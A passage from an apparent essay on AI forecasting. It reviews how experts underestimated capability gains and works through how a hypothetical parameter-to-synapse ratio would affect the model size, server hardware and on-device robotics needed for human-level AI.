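Forecasters who use measured abilities have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that expert forecasters of world events underestimated it most, while AI researchers did somewhat better. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and called her forecast much too conservative.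 METR's later figure of up to 27 hours was close to her original forecast, but the tasks had changed, so it doesn't settle whether that forecast was too conservative.

### What a value of r could still add

Extrapolation works only for abilities that models already have to some degree. If models barely learn on the job, there is no trend to extend, and forecasters need another way to judge whether size is the obstacle, such as a reliable r for learning. If r were near 1, a model might have to be about 20 times larger than today's to learn as well as a person. If r were 0.01, today's models would already be large enough, and forecasters would have to look for the problem in the training method.

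The ratio also affects how much hardware human-level AI needs to run. If r is 1, a model needs 10^14 parameters, which take up 50 terabytes at 4 bits each. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so the model would need about 45 servers. With an r of 0.01, it would need about half the memory of one server. A company can use the same copy of the parameters for many conversations at once, so an AI worker wouldn't cost 100 times as much with an r of 1 as with an r of 0.01.

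A robot or car that can't rely on a connection to a data centre has no such advantage. The 32 billion parameters that fit in many Teslas would be equivalent to 3.2 trillion synapses, or about 3% of a brain, at an r of 0.01, but to only 0.03% of a brain at an r of 1. A high r could therefore delay human-level physical skill until well after models in data centres can do office work.
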